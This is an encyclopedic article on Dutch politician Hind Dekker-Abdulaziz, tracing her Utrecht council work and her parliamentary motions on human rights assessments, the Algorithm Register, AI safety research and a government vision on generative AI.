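# Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz: career and parliamentary work on algorithms and AI

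## Her career before, in and after parliament

Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz (born 1981) is an Iraqi-born Dutch politician of the social-liberal party Democrats 66 (D66). After almost four years on the Utrecht city council, she sat in the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, from 25 January 2022 until December 2023. She was D66's spokesperson there on digital affairs. Her main initiatives were motions, which are requests from the House to the government that carry political weight but are not law. They dealt with human rights tests and public registration for algorithms used by government bodies, research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), and a government-wide position on generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, sound or code).

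When she arrived, the House had only recently set up a standing Committee on Digital Affairs, and the cabinet that took office in January 2022 had a state secretary, or junior minister, for digitalisation. The childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, had made members wary of risk profiles and automated decisions.

### The Utrecht city council, 2018–2022

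The Tweede Kamer's *Nevenactiviteiten en belangen van de leden* (2022), the register of members' declared outside posts and interests, has one entry for her, as a paid councillor in Utrecht from 21 March 2018 to 20 January 2022. She had stood on the D66 list in the 2018 municipal election and received a little over 900 personal votes.

Most of what is known about her work on the Utrecht city council comes from the minutes of her last evening there (Gemeenteraad Utrecht, 2022). They record a farewell speech by the mayor, Sharon Dijksma, and a reply by Dekker-Abdulaziz, who followed the meeting from home. Both speeches are friendly and ceremonial, but specific about the subjects she worked on. She spent much of her time on housing, including affordable homes for sale, the shortage of student rooms, the long queues for social housing and the allocation of some of that housing by lottery. She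 named Bülent Işik of the Labour Party (PvdA) as an ally on mouldy homes, Jantine Zwinkels of the Christian Democrats (CDA) on affordable purchase and mid-priced rent, and Floor de Koning of GroenLinks on the housing shortage generally. With the local party Student & Starter, she pressed for more lottery homes and for homes that friends can rent together.

She also worked on road safety. Dijksma singled out the motion "Every child safely to school", which led, among other things, to cycling safety work in the centre of Leidsche Rijn, a large new district in the west of the city.

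Dekker-Abdulaziz already worked on digital policy while on the Utrecht council, where she and her D66 colleagues wrote a "Techvisie", a paper on technology in the city. She said the paper gave digital policy a standing of its own in Utrecht, and that the council, the city executive and the civil service had all embraced the city's Digital City vision. She also organised meetings on digitalisation with the council's clerks and municipal officials. Dijksma described her as someone who devoured files, was allergic to nonsense and was fond of an Excel table.

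When she left the council, she gave her fellow councillors a sticker for digital doorbells, to warn passers-by that they were being filmed. She explained that she had a love-hate relationship with cameras in public spaces. She said she would work on digital government and privacy in The Hague, and hoped to keep the country alert to "ethics, algorithms and fundamental rights".

### How she entered the House

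Dekker-Abdulaziz did not win a seat in the general election of March 2021, contrary to some short accounts of her career. She stood 28th on the D66 list, and the party won 24 seats. Dutch voters choose a candidate on a party list, and a candidate with enough personal votes can take a seat ahead of those placed higher. The threshold, a quarter of the votes needed for one seat, was roughly 17,000 in that election, and she received 7,806.

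A seat opened for her ten months later, when Hans Vijlbrief left the House to become a state secretary in Mark Rutte's fourth cabinet. A Dutch member who joins the government must give up the seat, and the electoral authority then offers it, without a by-election, to the next candidate on the same party's list who doesn't already have one.

According to the opening lines of the Utrecht minutes, both politicians departing that evening were joining the Rutte cabinet. Only the alderman Maarten van Ooijen was, as a state secretary. Dekker-Abdulaziz was going to parliament, which supervises the cabinet.

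Dekker-Abdulaziz was sworn in a week after the other new members because of quarantine rules, according to the Tweede Kamer's official record, *Beëdiging van mevrouw Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66)*. Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party (SP), who later became one of her regular opponents in debates on digital policy, reported for the committee that checks new members' credentials.

### What a spokesperson does, and what happens to a motion

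Each member of a Dutch parliamentary party is its spokesperson (*woordvoerder*) for a handful of subjects. The spokesperson reads the government's letters and bills, questions the minister, drafts motions and advises colleagues how to vote. On most subjects the rest of the group follows that advice, so a member with a narrow portfolio can have a lot of influence on the subjects in it.

Much of the work takes place in committee debates. Party spokespersons question a minister or state secretary, who answers, and a second, shorter round usually follows. Members cannot table motions in an ordinary committee debate. A member who is dissatisfied with an answer, or who wants to get a promise in writing, asks for a "two-minute debate" in the full House. Each speaker then has two minutes, only enough to read out a motion or two. The minister gives a verdict on every motion, and the House votes on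 a later day.

Three of these verdicts matter for the motions discussed below:

| Verdict | Dutch term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Advised against | *ontraden* | The minister considers the request unwise, unnecessary or unworkable and asks members to reject it. The House may adopt it anyway. |
| Left to the House | *oordeel Kamer* | The minister has no objection and leaves the decision to the vote. For parties in the coalition this is usually a green light. |
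| Taken over | *overgenomen* | The government accepts the request as it stands. If no member objects, there is no vote. |

The government decides how to carry out a motion after the House adopts it, and can be slow to do so. In the Tweede Kamer's *Hoofdlijnendebat Digitale zaken*, the record of a long plenary debate on digital policy on 30 June 2022, Leijten was still asking the government to carry out a motion adopted in 2018. The motion called for a single digital budget, so that members could see what the government spent on information technology. She said the government's systems cost 5.6 billion euros, spread over ministers whom the House had to question one by one.

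A motion also needs votes from other parties, because D66 had 24 seats and a majority takes 76 votes when every member is present. Lisa van Ginneken, the other D66 member on digital affairs, said that a member of parliament needs a good idea and a majority to change the world. The Speaker recalled the remark when Van Ginneken left the House.

### Questioning a state secretary of her own party

At the time, D66 governed with the liberal-conservative VVD, the CDA and the ChristenUnie. The state secretary for digitalisation, Alexandra van Huffelen, was also from D66. Dekker-Abdulaziz therefore spent much of her term questioning a party colleague about policies that their party had helped write into the coalition agreement.

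A coalition member can often sound out the minister before tabling a motion and adjust the wording until the minister's verdict is favourable, and the other governing parties have less reason to vote against it. But she also shares responsibility for what the government does, a point Leijten pressed in the June 2022 debate. Leijten told Van Ginneken that the House had dealt with several bills on data-driven decisions, which Dekker-Abdulaziz had handled for D66. She regretted that the party had voted in favour in the end, because in her view the profiling in those bills had simply continued after the benefits scandal. This is an opponent's summary, and Leijten did not name the bills at that point. It is also weaker evidence of what Dekker-Abdulaziz had argued inside the party than of how D66 voted. Still, Leijten identified a real difficulty for a spokesperson who had come to The Hague to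 guard fundamental rights.

Van Huffelen's authority was also limited. A week before that debate, members had discussed data centres with three ministers but no state secretary. When they asked why, the minister of Economic Affairs replied that the subject was not part of Van Huffelen's portfolio. Leijten complained that five or six members of the government shared responsibility for digital policy, so that in effect no one was responsible. Van Weerdenburg, the spokesperson of the PVV, Geert Wilders's party, agreed with Leijten and proposed giving the state secretary a joint lead on data centres. For Dekker-Abdulaziz, this meant that a promise from Van Huffelen about algorithms across government still depended on other ministries and municipalities to carry it out.

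### Sharing the digital portfolio

D66 had two members on digital affairs, while most parties had one. Van Ginneken, the first of the two, had won the title of most digitally aware member of the House in 2021. In January 2022 she said on the radio that she was very glad to have Dekker-Abdulaziz as reinforcement. The mayor of Utrecht quoted the interview in her farewell speech and said she hoped Dekker-Abdulaziz would win the title next.

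Dekker-Abdulaziz's side of the portfolio, as she described it on leaving Utrecht, was digital government and privacy. This included algorithms, since the ones that worried the House most were those that public bodies use to select citizens for checks. Both D66 members still attended broad debates. When the Tweede Kamer committee met three members of the government together, the chair greeted nine members by name, two from D66 and one from each of seven other parties.

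Most parties had five minutes to speak in the debate of 30 June, according to the Tweede Kamer's list of speakers, *Sprekerslijst* (2022). D66 split its time equally between Dekker-Abdulaziz and Van Ginneken, who spoke one after the other for two and a half minutes each.

She also took turns chairing committee meetings. At one debate on digital government, she opened the meeting, welcomed Van Huffelen and announced that she would also speak for D66 (Tweede Kamer, 2023). By custom, a chair hands over to a colleague while speaking for her party. Six members attended, including her. Such small meetings are normal in The Hague, and much of the detailed supervision of digital policy took place in them.

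The portfolio also included smaller subjects, such as civil servants' use of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, on their phones. The House had been worried for some time about technology from countries that run cyber operations against the Netherlands. In June 2022 Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD had asked about Chinese cameras, including some that filmed the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and Van Huffelen was to study how the government could keep equipment from such countries out of public tenders. Another smaller subject was the archiving of the .nl web domain, so that people can still consult Dutch websites after their owners have changed or deleted them.

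### Departure in December 2023

The Rutte cabinet fell in July 2023 and an early election followed in November. Dekker-Abdulaziz stood again, but at 46th on the D66 list she was too low to win a seat even if the party had kept all 24 of its seats. She received 580 votes, and D66 fell to nine seats.

It is harder to say whether she had wanted a higher place. Dutch parties often put departing members low on the list as a gesture of support, but they also sometimes rank sitting members lower than those members had hoped. The election figures fit either explanation. In the farewell, the Speaker said that Mark Strolenberg of the VVD had chosen not to stand again and that Kauthar Bouchallikh of GroenLinks was leaving on principle, but gave no reason for Dekker-Abdulaziz's departure.

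At that farewell, on 5 December 2023, the Speaker, Vera Bergkamp, told Dekker-Abdulaziz that she had very quickly proved herself "the digital conscience of the House". Bergkamp praised her critical eye for the risks of technology and her constructive attitude to its opportunities, and called her serious and persistent but always approachable. She also credited her with making history through the House's first AI-written motion. The Tweede Kamer published the text of the speech as *Toespraak Voorzitter* (2023), and its official report of the sitting has almost the same wording.

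The phrase about the digital conscience is the best-known verdict on her time in parliament, but it deserves some caution. Bergkamp belonged to the same party, D66, and said a few kind sentences that day about each of some forty departing colleagues, at least thirteen of them from D66. Van Ginneken, who left on the same day, was also complimented for her digital work. The tribute does show that the House associated Dekker-Abdulaziz with digital issues after less than two years, and that people remembered the AI-written motion.

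### After parliament

Her work on algorithms continued in local government, where she had started. As a former member of the House, Dekker-Abdulaziz introduced councillors in Dordrecht to digitalisation in a presentation titled *Digitalisering in de gemeenteraad*. The slides are undated but link to a government announcement of 18 January 2024, so she must have finished them on or after that day.

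She began with the breadth of the subject, which included AI, smart cities, data and privacy, but also fibre-optic cables, internet access in the city, decent public services and residents who struggle with computers. She then turned to algorithms in municipalities and what a councillor should look out for. Her two cases were the use of postcodes in admissions to primary schools in Utrecht and "Slim melden" ("smart reporting"). The slides give only the titles of the cases, but a rule that sorts children by postcode needs no AI, so she seems to have used "algorithms" to cover more than AI.

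The last part covered the cabinet's newly published vision on generative AI, the provisional agreement of December 2023 on the EU's AI Act, and an analysis by the association of Dutch municipalities of how the European digital laws relate to each other. She had pressed for a government position on generative AI while in the House, and she was now explaining the result to local politicians who would have to work with it.

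## Human rights tests and public registration for government algorithms

In Dutch politics, the word "algorithm" covers anything from a fixed rule that issues a speeding fine to a self-learning model that predicts who will commit fraud. Two cases had shown members of the House how such systems can discriminate. In the childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority's model scored applications for the risk of error or fraud and treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority. In Rotterdam, the city used a model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. In a debate on 28 March 2023, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*, Renske Leijten of the SP said that a single woman on welfare with a second nationality got a high score and so counted as a fraudster. Her summary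 was polemical, since a high score led to an investigation, not a finding of fraud, and Rotterdam had stopped using the model in 2021.

State Secretary Alexandra van Huffelen gave three reasons for such failures in a letter to the House dated 7 July 2023, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*. Public bodies set no clear criteria before they built an algorithm, they checked its design too late, and supervisors often did not know that an algorithm was in use or how it worked. Dekker-Abdulaziz's motions mainly addressed the last two problems, proposing a human rights assessment for the late checks and a public register for the lack of information.

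### The assessment and the register

Researchers at Utrecht University developed the human rights assessment, known by its Dutch initials IAMA, for the Interior Ministry in 2021 and published a second version in 2026. *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis et al., 2026) describes it as a tool for discussion and decision-making. People from different disciplines who develop or use an algorithm work through a list of questions together. They can use the assessment for AI systems and for simpler algorithms.

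The 2021 version, which was current during her term, has four parts:

1. **Why.** The group writes down what problem the algorithm should solve, which public values are at stake, what the legal basis is and who is responsible.
2. **What.** It examines the data, including their quality and possible bias, and then the algorithm itself, including its accuracy and whether anyone can explain its results.
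3. **How.** It decides what officials will do with the output, whether they can overrule it, what citizens will hear about it and how the organisation will monitor it.
4. **Human rights.** It tests whether the algorithm interferes with a right and whether it can justify the interference.

The fourth part has seven steps. The group identifies which right is affected, looks up any specific legislation and estimates how serious the interference is. It then states the algorithm's aims, asks whether the algorithm achieves them, looks for a less intrusive alternative, and weighs the benefit against the harm. For a model that selects welfare recipients for investigation, the rights would include privacy and equal treatment, and a less intrusive alternative might be a random sample.

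The test has no pass mark, and no outside body has to approve the answers, so the result depends largely on who takes part and how honest they are. In a committee debate, Barbara Kathmann of the PvdA said that "a fool with a tool is still a fool", warning against expecting too much of such instruments.

The Algorithm Register is a public website that the government launched in December 2022. Each government organisation writes its own entries and is responsible for them. An entry gives the algorithm's purpose, its expected consequences and the reasons its use is proportionate. It also has fields for the legal basis, the data, how the algorithm works, the role of officials in the decision, and any human rights or privacy assessment. Citizens can look up an algorithm, but Van Huffelen said that the register was mainly for researchers and interest groups. Evert Jan Slootweg of the CDA found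 that many early entries had no clear description of what the algorithm was used for.

### The 2022 motion on compulsory assessments

Two months after entering the House, Dekker-Abdulaziz co-signed a motion by Kauthar Bouchallikh of GroenLinks, *Motie van de leden Bouchallikh en Dekker-Abdulaziz* (2022). They asked the government to require a human rights assessment before anyone uses an algorithm to evaluate people or make decisions about them, and to have organisations publish the assessments where possible.

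The House adopted the motion on 5 April 2022 with the support of all four coalition parties. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Digitale overheid, datagebruik en algoritmen, digitale identiteit* (2022) lists four parties against: the orthodox Protestant SGP and the right-wing JA21, PVV and Forum voor Democratie (FVD). D66 supported making the government examine its profiling, but on the same day it voted against a motion by Leijten to stop risk profiling of people who were not under specific suspicion.

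Van Huffelen replied six months later in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2022). She said she would make an agreement with the ministries to carry out an IAMA "or a similar instrument" for IT projects involving high-risk algorithms. This was less than the House had asked for, since the motion called for an obligation covering every algorithm that evaluates people or helps decide about them.

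"High-risk" is a category in the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft at the time. The Act prohibits some uses of AI and lists others as high-risk, including many in public benefits, policing, migration, education and recruitment. AI that serves as a safety component in certain products is also high-risk. High-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, accuracy, transparency and human oversight. Van Huffelen told the House, for example, that an algorithm that helps decide whether someone gets a benefit is high-risk, while one that controls a lift or a traffic light is not. The Act covers only AI, so a simple scoring rule can fall outside it even if it does a lot of harm.

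### The committee debate of February 2023

On 15 February 2023 the Committee on Digital Affairs debated the government's use of algorithms for three hours. Dekker-Abdulaziz called it a double-edged sword, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023). She said algorithms saved time and made government more efficient, but incorrect use carried risks, and politicians had to set the conditions and arrange supervision. Leijten wanted to discuss first which decisions the government should leave to algorithms at all.

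Dekker-Abdulaziz argued for a limited but compulsory register. She wanted central government to be required to disclose its algorithms to anyone affected by them, while existing supervisors monitored the algorithms in their own sectors. She feared that a register covering too much would become an unmanageable mass of data. Marieke Koekkoek of Volt, a pro-European party, wanted a single register covering every public and semi-public body, with a legal basis as soon as possible.

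Dekker-Abdulaziz was disappointed that so few government organisations had registered algorithms voluntarily. When Van Huffelen promised to urge her fellow ministers to register theirs, Dekker-Abdulaziz replied that D66 would rather oblige them, and asked whether this could happen before the AI Act or alongside it. Van Huffelen said she was working on an obligation but that legislation takes time. When Dekker-Abdulaziz asked for a deadline, Van Huffelen answered that she aimed to fill the register by the end of the year, and she confirmed to another member that she meant central government.

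Bouchallikh told the committee that nobody had yet carried out any of the assessments, and Dekker-Abdulaziz supported her questions. Van Huffelen disagreed, saying that the tax authority, the agency that collects fines, and several municipalities and provinces had already used the IAMA, but that the register did not yet show it. If so, the public could not easily check whether the House's 2022 request was having any effect.

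The House had earlier asked ministries to search their systems for discriminatory algorithms and misused personal data, and Dekker-Abdulaziz and Leijten were its rapporteurs on that search. Van Huffelen wanted the government's internal audit service to check the results, but Leijten objected that the service also advised ministries on their systems. Van Huffelen agreed to wait until the rapporteurs had proposed who should do the check.

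### Access to personal data

Dekker-Abdulaziz also accused the government of collecting too much data. Van Huffelen denied that officials gathered data for pleasure. Dekker-Abdulaziz answered that she was not shaming the government for fun. She cited a finding by the Court of Audit, which examines government spending and performance, that the police collected more data than their calculations required. She asked for a two-minute debate, partly to pursue the point.

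In that debate, on 28 March, Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023), in *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz*, cited another Court of Audit finding, that the organisations responsible for six of the nine algorithms it had examined did not manage access to the data properly. She asked for a compulsory check before the government collects or processes personal data, so that only people who need the data can see them. When Leijten asked whether this included the national population register, she said that as far as D66 was concerned it did.

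Van Huffelen accepted the motion, which she regarded as support for existing policy because European privacy law and the government's own security standard already required strict control of access. This made the motion easy to accept, but it probably had little effect. The Court of Audit had found organisations that did not manage access properly despite these rules, and Van Huffelen announced no new steps to make them comply.

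### The dispute over compulsory registration

The main disagreement that day was over two motions by Kathmann and Stephan van Baarle of DENK, a party that campaigns against discrimination. In one, they asked the government to define high-risk algorithms concretely, list all those in use and put them in the register. In the other, they asked it to require government bodies to register all high-risk algorithms before the end of 2023, whatever happened to the AI Act.

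Dekker-Abdulaziz agreed that a good definition was necessary, but the EU was already working on one. She asked Van Baarle whether he agreed that the Netherlands should use the same definition rather than invent another. He would not commit. He said the European draft used a list of sectors, and he doubted that such a list would catch every algorithm that discriminates. In February he had repeatedly asked Van Huffelen how many high-risk algorithms the government used, and she could not tell him.

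Van Huffelen advised against both motions. She preferred one definition for all of Europe because developers abroad make many of the algorithms the Dutch government uses. She first had to decide exactly what a register entry should contain, and would rely on voluntary cooperation for the time being. Van Baarle replied that he was sick of guidance documents and references to the AI Act.

Members disagreed about the size of the register. Van Baarle and Kathmann wrote that ministries had reported 86 algorithms to the Court of Audit but that only 28 were in the register. Hawre Rahimi of the VVD said that he saw 109 and asked whether there was a second register. He added that he saw the number rise every week, although he had given the same figure six weeks earlier. Van Baarle thought the difference came from the Court of Audit's inventory, but it is more likely that the members were counting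 different things. In February, Bouchallikh had said that central government had registered fewer than 30 algorithms, while the total of 109 would also include those of municipalities and other bodies.

The House rejected both motions on 4 April 2023, and the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2023) shows that D66 voted against them. D66's vote on the definition was consistent with what Dekker-Abdulaziz had said in the debate. Its vote on registration is less consistent with her remark in February that D66 would rather oblige the government to use the register, although the motion went further than her own proposal by covering every level of government and setting a deadline nine months away.

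That day, D66 supported another motion by Van Baarle and Kathmann, for compulsory safeguards against discrimination, although the state secretary had advised against it. D66 also voted for an amended motion by Leijten to end the blanket exemption for law enforcement algorithms. Under Leijten's motion, an authority could still keep an algorithm secret to protect investigations, but it would have to give reasons and let the supervisor inspect the algorithm. The House rejected the motion on discrimination safeguards and adopted Leijten's.

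### The June 2023 motion

Ten weeks later, on 13 June, Dekker-Abdulaziz proposed an obligation of her own in a debate on the annual reports of three ministries. In *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz* (2023), she argued that citizens had too little opportunity to check whether government algorithms obeyed the law and respected human rights, and that officials made little use of the two instruments designed for this. She asked the government to register all new high-risk algorithms used in central government from then on, and to subject them to an IAMA. Each ministry would also report to the House every year on its progress in registering existing and new algorithms.

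| Motion | Algorithms | Organisations | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchallikh and Dekker-Abdulaziz, March 2022 | All that evaluate people or help decide about them | No limit stated | Assessment before use, published where possible | Adopted |
| Van Baarle and Kathmann, March 2023 | All high-risk algorithms | All government bodies | Compulsory registration within the year | Rejected |
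| Dekker-Abdulaziz, June 2023 | New high-risk algorithms | Central government | Compulsory registration and assessment, with yearly reports by ministry | Adopted |

Her motion covered fewer algorithms and organisations than the other two. This was practical because the cabinet could instruct its own ministries without waiting for a law, whereas an obligation for municipalities would normally need one. However, the motion did not require assessments of algorithms already in use, although such systems had caused the scandals. Existing algorithms appeared only in the yearly reports on registration.

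The House adopted the motion on 20 June. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Jaarverslagen en slotwetten BZK, EZK en JenV 2022 inzake digitalisering* (2023), only JA21, the PVV, FVD and Groep Van Haga, a small right-wing group, voted against. The SGP voted in favour, although it had opposed compulsory assessments in 2022. JA21 and FVD had supported compulsory registration in April, so they may have objected to the human rights assessment, which they had opposed in 2022.

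Computable, a Dutch IT trade publication, overstated the force of a motion when it reported that the government must register and assess these algorithms from now on. Computable also described the central register as still to come, although it had launched six months earlier.

### What the government did with the motions

Van Huffelen promised in her letter of 7 July 2023 to carry out the June motion, using the latest draft of the AI Act to determine which algorithms were high-risk. The letter came with a first version of the government's framework for using algorithms, intended for all levels of government. A human rights test was only a recommended measure in that framework.

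She refused to introduce a bill on compulsory registration before the AI Act was final. She argued that a separate Dutch bill would not become law any sooner and that its rules might not fit the European ones. But she accepted part of Van Baarle's concern about the European definition. Simple systems outside the Act had led to discrimination in the past, and she wanted extra registration rules for some of them too.

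The register had grown only from 109 to 123 algorithms between December 2022 and the end of June 2023, which Van Huffelen admitted was not good enough. The ministries had now agreed to bring it up to date in 2025, with at least the high-risk algorithms included. In February 2023 she had told the committee that central government should finish that year, so the deadline had slipped by up to two years in five months, even though the House had just voted for a stricter approach. She also said the ministries would report their progress every year, as Dekker-Abdulaziz had asked.

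By early 2025 a new state secretary, Zsolt Szabó, was responsible for the register and aimed to fill it by the end of that year. In a debate on 20 February, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*, Jesse Six Dijkstra of the centrist party NSC said the register's content was still "very limited". Doğukan Ergin of DENK claimed that it contained 4% of the government's algorithms. He gave no source, and the percentage depends on the total number of algorithms, which the government had long been unable to estimate. Szabó did not dispute the figure and answered that he was working on the register and had deadlines for the coming years.

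Six Dijkstra asked each ministry for a plan to register "impactful" algorithms, in addition to its plans for high-risk AI. The government's guidance for the register puts the two in separate categories, and algorithms that select people for checks fall in the impactful category. Van Baarle therefore had some reason to doubt the EU definition, because a ministry could register all its high-risk AI and still leave out the kind of risk selection that had worried the House since the benefits scandal.

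In May, Michiel van Nispen of the SP complained more sharply, in *Motie van het lid Van Nispen* (Van Nispen, 2025), that the government had not carried out the House's request to publish algorithms and automated selection tools. He asked it to do so after all, and to put every algorithm that might use risk profiling in the register. The House adopted his motion on 20 May with the support of D66 (Tweede Kamer, 2025). The motion shows that two years of promises had not produced the openness the House wanted. It does not prove that the ministries had ignored Dekker-Abdulaziz's motion on new high-risk algorithms, because Van Nispen's complaint concerned a wider request.

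In a letter to the Senate of 2 December 2025, the government said that central government had agreed in 2022 to examine how new high-risk AI systems affect human rights, and that organisations could use the IAMA or something comparable to do this (Eerste Kamer, 2025). This was close to what Van Huffelen had first offered, before Dekker-Abdulaziz asked for the IAMA itself in the June 2023 motion. In another letter to senators, also published by the Eerste Kamer, the government linked the 2022 motion by Bouchallikh and Dekker-Abdulaziz to the obligations in the AI Act.

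A legal duty to carry out assessments was therefore to come from the EU. According to the letter of December 2025, users of new high-risk AI systems would have to assess the consequences for fundamental rights from 3 August 2026. But two weeks before the letter, the European Commission had proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as public benefits and policing. The date in the letter therefore does not prove that the duty took effect in 2026.

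The AI Act requires public bodies to register high-risk systems in an EU database, not in the Dutch Algorithm Register. In 2023, Van Huffelen warned that the EU entries would probably contain too little information about how governments use algorithms, and said that additional Dutch rules would be desirable.

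## The 2023 motions on AI safety research and generative AI

Dekker-Abdulaziz's motions on human rights tests and registration dealt with algorithms that public bodies had chosen to use. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, reached pupils, employees and civil servants without public bodies having decided to adopt it. On 28 March 2023, she tabled two motions about the rapid development of AI. In one, she asked the government to consider how it could encourage research on AI safety. In the other, she asked it to set out its view of new AI products such as generative AI. The House adopted both a week later. The motion on generative AI led to a long policy document, but the motion on safety research has had no visible result.

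### The risks she described

She had first raised these subjects in January, when she and fellow D66 member Van Meenen sent the cabinet written questions about ChatGPT in schools, the ethical use of AI by companies and the effect on jobs (Dekker-Abdulaziz and Van Meenen, 2023, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). They also asked whether the government's AI action plan could still cope with recent developments. In March, the cabinet replied that it shared their concerns about education and mentioned biased answers, cheating in writing assignments, disinformation and phishing. It did not yet know what AI would mean for schools. Its answer on the labour market opened with a ChatGPT-generated passage stating that the effect on Dutch jobs was unknown.

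Her fullest statement on AI came a week after she sent the questions, in a committee debate on 25 January. She chaired the meeting, and only three other members attended. According to the Tweede Kamer's report, she compared AI to a growing wave that the Netherlands could surf if it prepared in time, but that would crash over the country if it was not careful. She expected AI to help science, develop medicines and create jobs, but she also called it a threat to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

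One of her examples was a student named Robin, who could not take an online exam during the pandemic because the camera did not recognise her due to her skin colour. Dekker-Abdulaziz feared that AI would carry existing inequality into the digital world. She also raised the use of people's photos and data without permission, and AI's energy consumption. On 28 March she added concerns about exam fraud and chatbots replacing human "thinking work", and said the big technology companies seemed to be racing to release the best AI application.

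In January she also asked whether the EU's AI Act would penalise a member state that wanted to protect human rights better than the others. Micky Adriaansens, the minister of Economic Affairs, called human rights a noble aim but thought stricter national rules would damage the Dutch position in the long run. She preferred to persuade the other member states. Dekker-Abdulaziz agreed that Europe should make the best rules, but said human rights were vital and not merely noble. She asked what the Netherlands would do if an insurer's AI excluded people. Adriaansens answered that the national supervisor could intervene and take the case to a European board.

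These harms come from existing systems or from how people and companies use them. She did not mention humans losing control of AI, or human extinction, in her January speech, her two speeches of 28 March or the motions, so these sources do not show whether she feared such outcomes or dismissed them.

### The motion on AI safety research

Dekker-Abdulaziz tabled the safety motion in the debate on government algorithms, after speaking about TikTok and reading out her motion on access to personal data. She said she had seventeen seconds left for the safety motion, and she gave no explanation beyond its text. The only question from another member was about the motion on personal data.

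In the motion, Dekker-Abdulaziz observed that AI development was accelerating and offered both opportunities and challenges. She cited an earlier warning from the WRR, the scientific council that advises the government on long-term policy, that AI applications had to be brought into line with society's norms and values. After "into line" she added the English term "AI alignment" in brackets. She concluded that AI could best develop according to this principle, and that this required new research, "also called AI safety research". She asked the government to consider how it could encourage such research, for example through NWO, the national research funder.

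One of her conclusions does not necessarily lead to the other. A country that wants AI to respect its values could rely on laws and supervision rather than new science. The case for research is stronger if developers do not yet know how to make a system follow those values. Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD had raised that problem in January, also speaking for the Party for the Animals on this point. She suggested "value alignment" as a way to keep advanced AI acting on values people consider important, and asked exactly how to build it in.

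The WRR's warning is harder to trace. Its report, *Opgave AI* (2021), describes AI as a "system technology", like electricity or the combustion engine, that will change society permanently, so society must embed it with care. In the debates of January and March 2023, members cited the report for this idea and for recommendations such as a coordination centre, AI diplomacy and a certificate for people who work with AI. Rajkowski credited the council with the diplomacy and the certificate, but not with value alignment. The motion does not quote the report, so "AI alignment" may be Dekker-Abdulaziz's own label for the council's argument.

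Researchers use "alignment" to mean making AI systems act according to human values and intentions, and some focus mainly on future systems far more capable than today's. Dekker-Abdulaziz defined it only as agreement with "our norms and values as human beings". That definition could cover both a chatbot that refuses to help someone discriminate and a highly capable system that pursues the wrong goal. The motion does not specify which kind of research she wanted.

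State Secretary Van Huffelen described the motion as a proposal for research on AI safety and left the decision on it to the House, according to the Tweede Kamer's record. The House adopted it unanimously on 4 April. Only two of the other nine motions from that debate, both by Evert Jan Slootweg of the CDA, were also adopted unanimously, according to the Tweede Kamer's voting record. But the safety motion was easy to support because it set no budget or deadline, did not ask for a report to the House, and asked the government only to "consider how" it could encourage research.

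There is no known government letter explaining how the motion was carried out, and no known NWO funding that refers to it. When the cabinet published its vision on generative AI in January 2024, it attached a list of the motions that the vision wholly or partly answered, Rijksoverheid's *Overzicht moties en toezeggingen*. The list includes three motions that Dekker-Abdulaziz signed, but not this one. Its absence does not prove that the government ignored it, since ministries also report on motions elsewhere, such as in their budget annexes.

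The government was already funding related research before the motion, mainly through ROBUST, a ten-year programme on trustworthy and explainable AI that started at the beginning of 2023. Adriaansens told the committee in January that NWO was contributing 25 million euros and her ministry another 7.5 million. The programme was to set up 17 research labs and train 170 doctoral candidates. Its subject overlaps with AI safety because researchers who can explain a model's output are more likely to find its faults. Dekker-Abdulaziz chaired the meeting where Adriaansens described ROBUST, but two months later she still asked for new research.

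### The motions on generative AI

Dekker-Abdulaziz had more time for her other motion, in a separate debate on AI that followed the one on government algorithms. Tweede Kamer's *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2023) records her saying that the Netherlands was not prepared for AI's influence on society. She considered the government's 2019 action plan long out of date, and in January she had already asked for an up-to-date AI strategy covering the whole cabinet.

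Dekker-Abdulaziz argued in the motion that some new AI products could be very valuable in government work, but that AI also carried risks, particularly within government. The House had earlier asked for a strategy on AI in education, and she pointed out that AI's influence went beyond schools. She asked the government for a single, comprehensive vision on the use, potential and risks of new AI products, such as generative AI. Adriaansens called this a very good idea, promised to work on it with Van Huffelen and left the decision on the motion to the House.

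Rajkowski tabled a companion motion. She mentioned chatbots that had told users they wanted to be human, and a newspaper report that morning about a suicide in Belgium after conversations with a chatbot. *Motie van het lid Rajkowski* (Rajkowski, 2023) called on the cabinet to list the harm AI could do to Dutch society, ask organisations how they were taking responsibility for reducing the risks before the AI Act applied, and inform the House by the summer of 2023.

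Van Weerdenburg of the PVV objected to the examples. She suspected that users had prompted the chatbots to talk in this way, and she warned against pretending that AI could already think for itself. Rajkowski conceded that this was possible, but said that a chatbot's output should always fit "our norms and values", whatever a user typed. She said a chatbot should refuse if asked to write a discriminatory algorithm. Her idea was close to the one in Dekker-Abdulaziz's safety motion, and she applied it to chatbots already in use.

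Before the vote, the two members signed each other's motions. *Gewijzigde motie van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Rajkowski* (Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski, 2023) kept the original request word for word and added only Rajkowski's name, which gave the motion open support from the VVD, the largest party in the House. On 4 April the House adopted both motions, with only Groep Van Haga voting against them (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie*, 2023).

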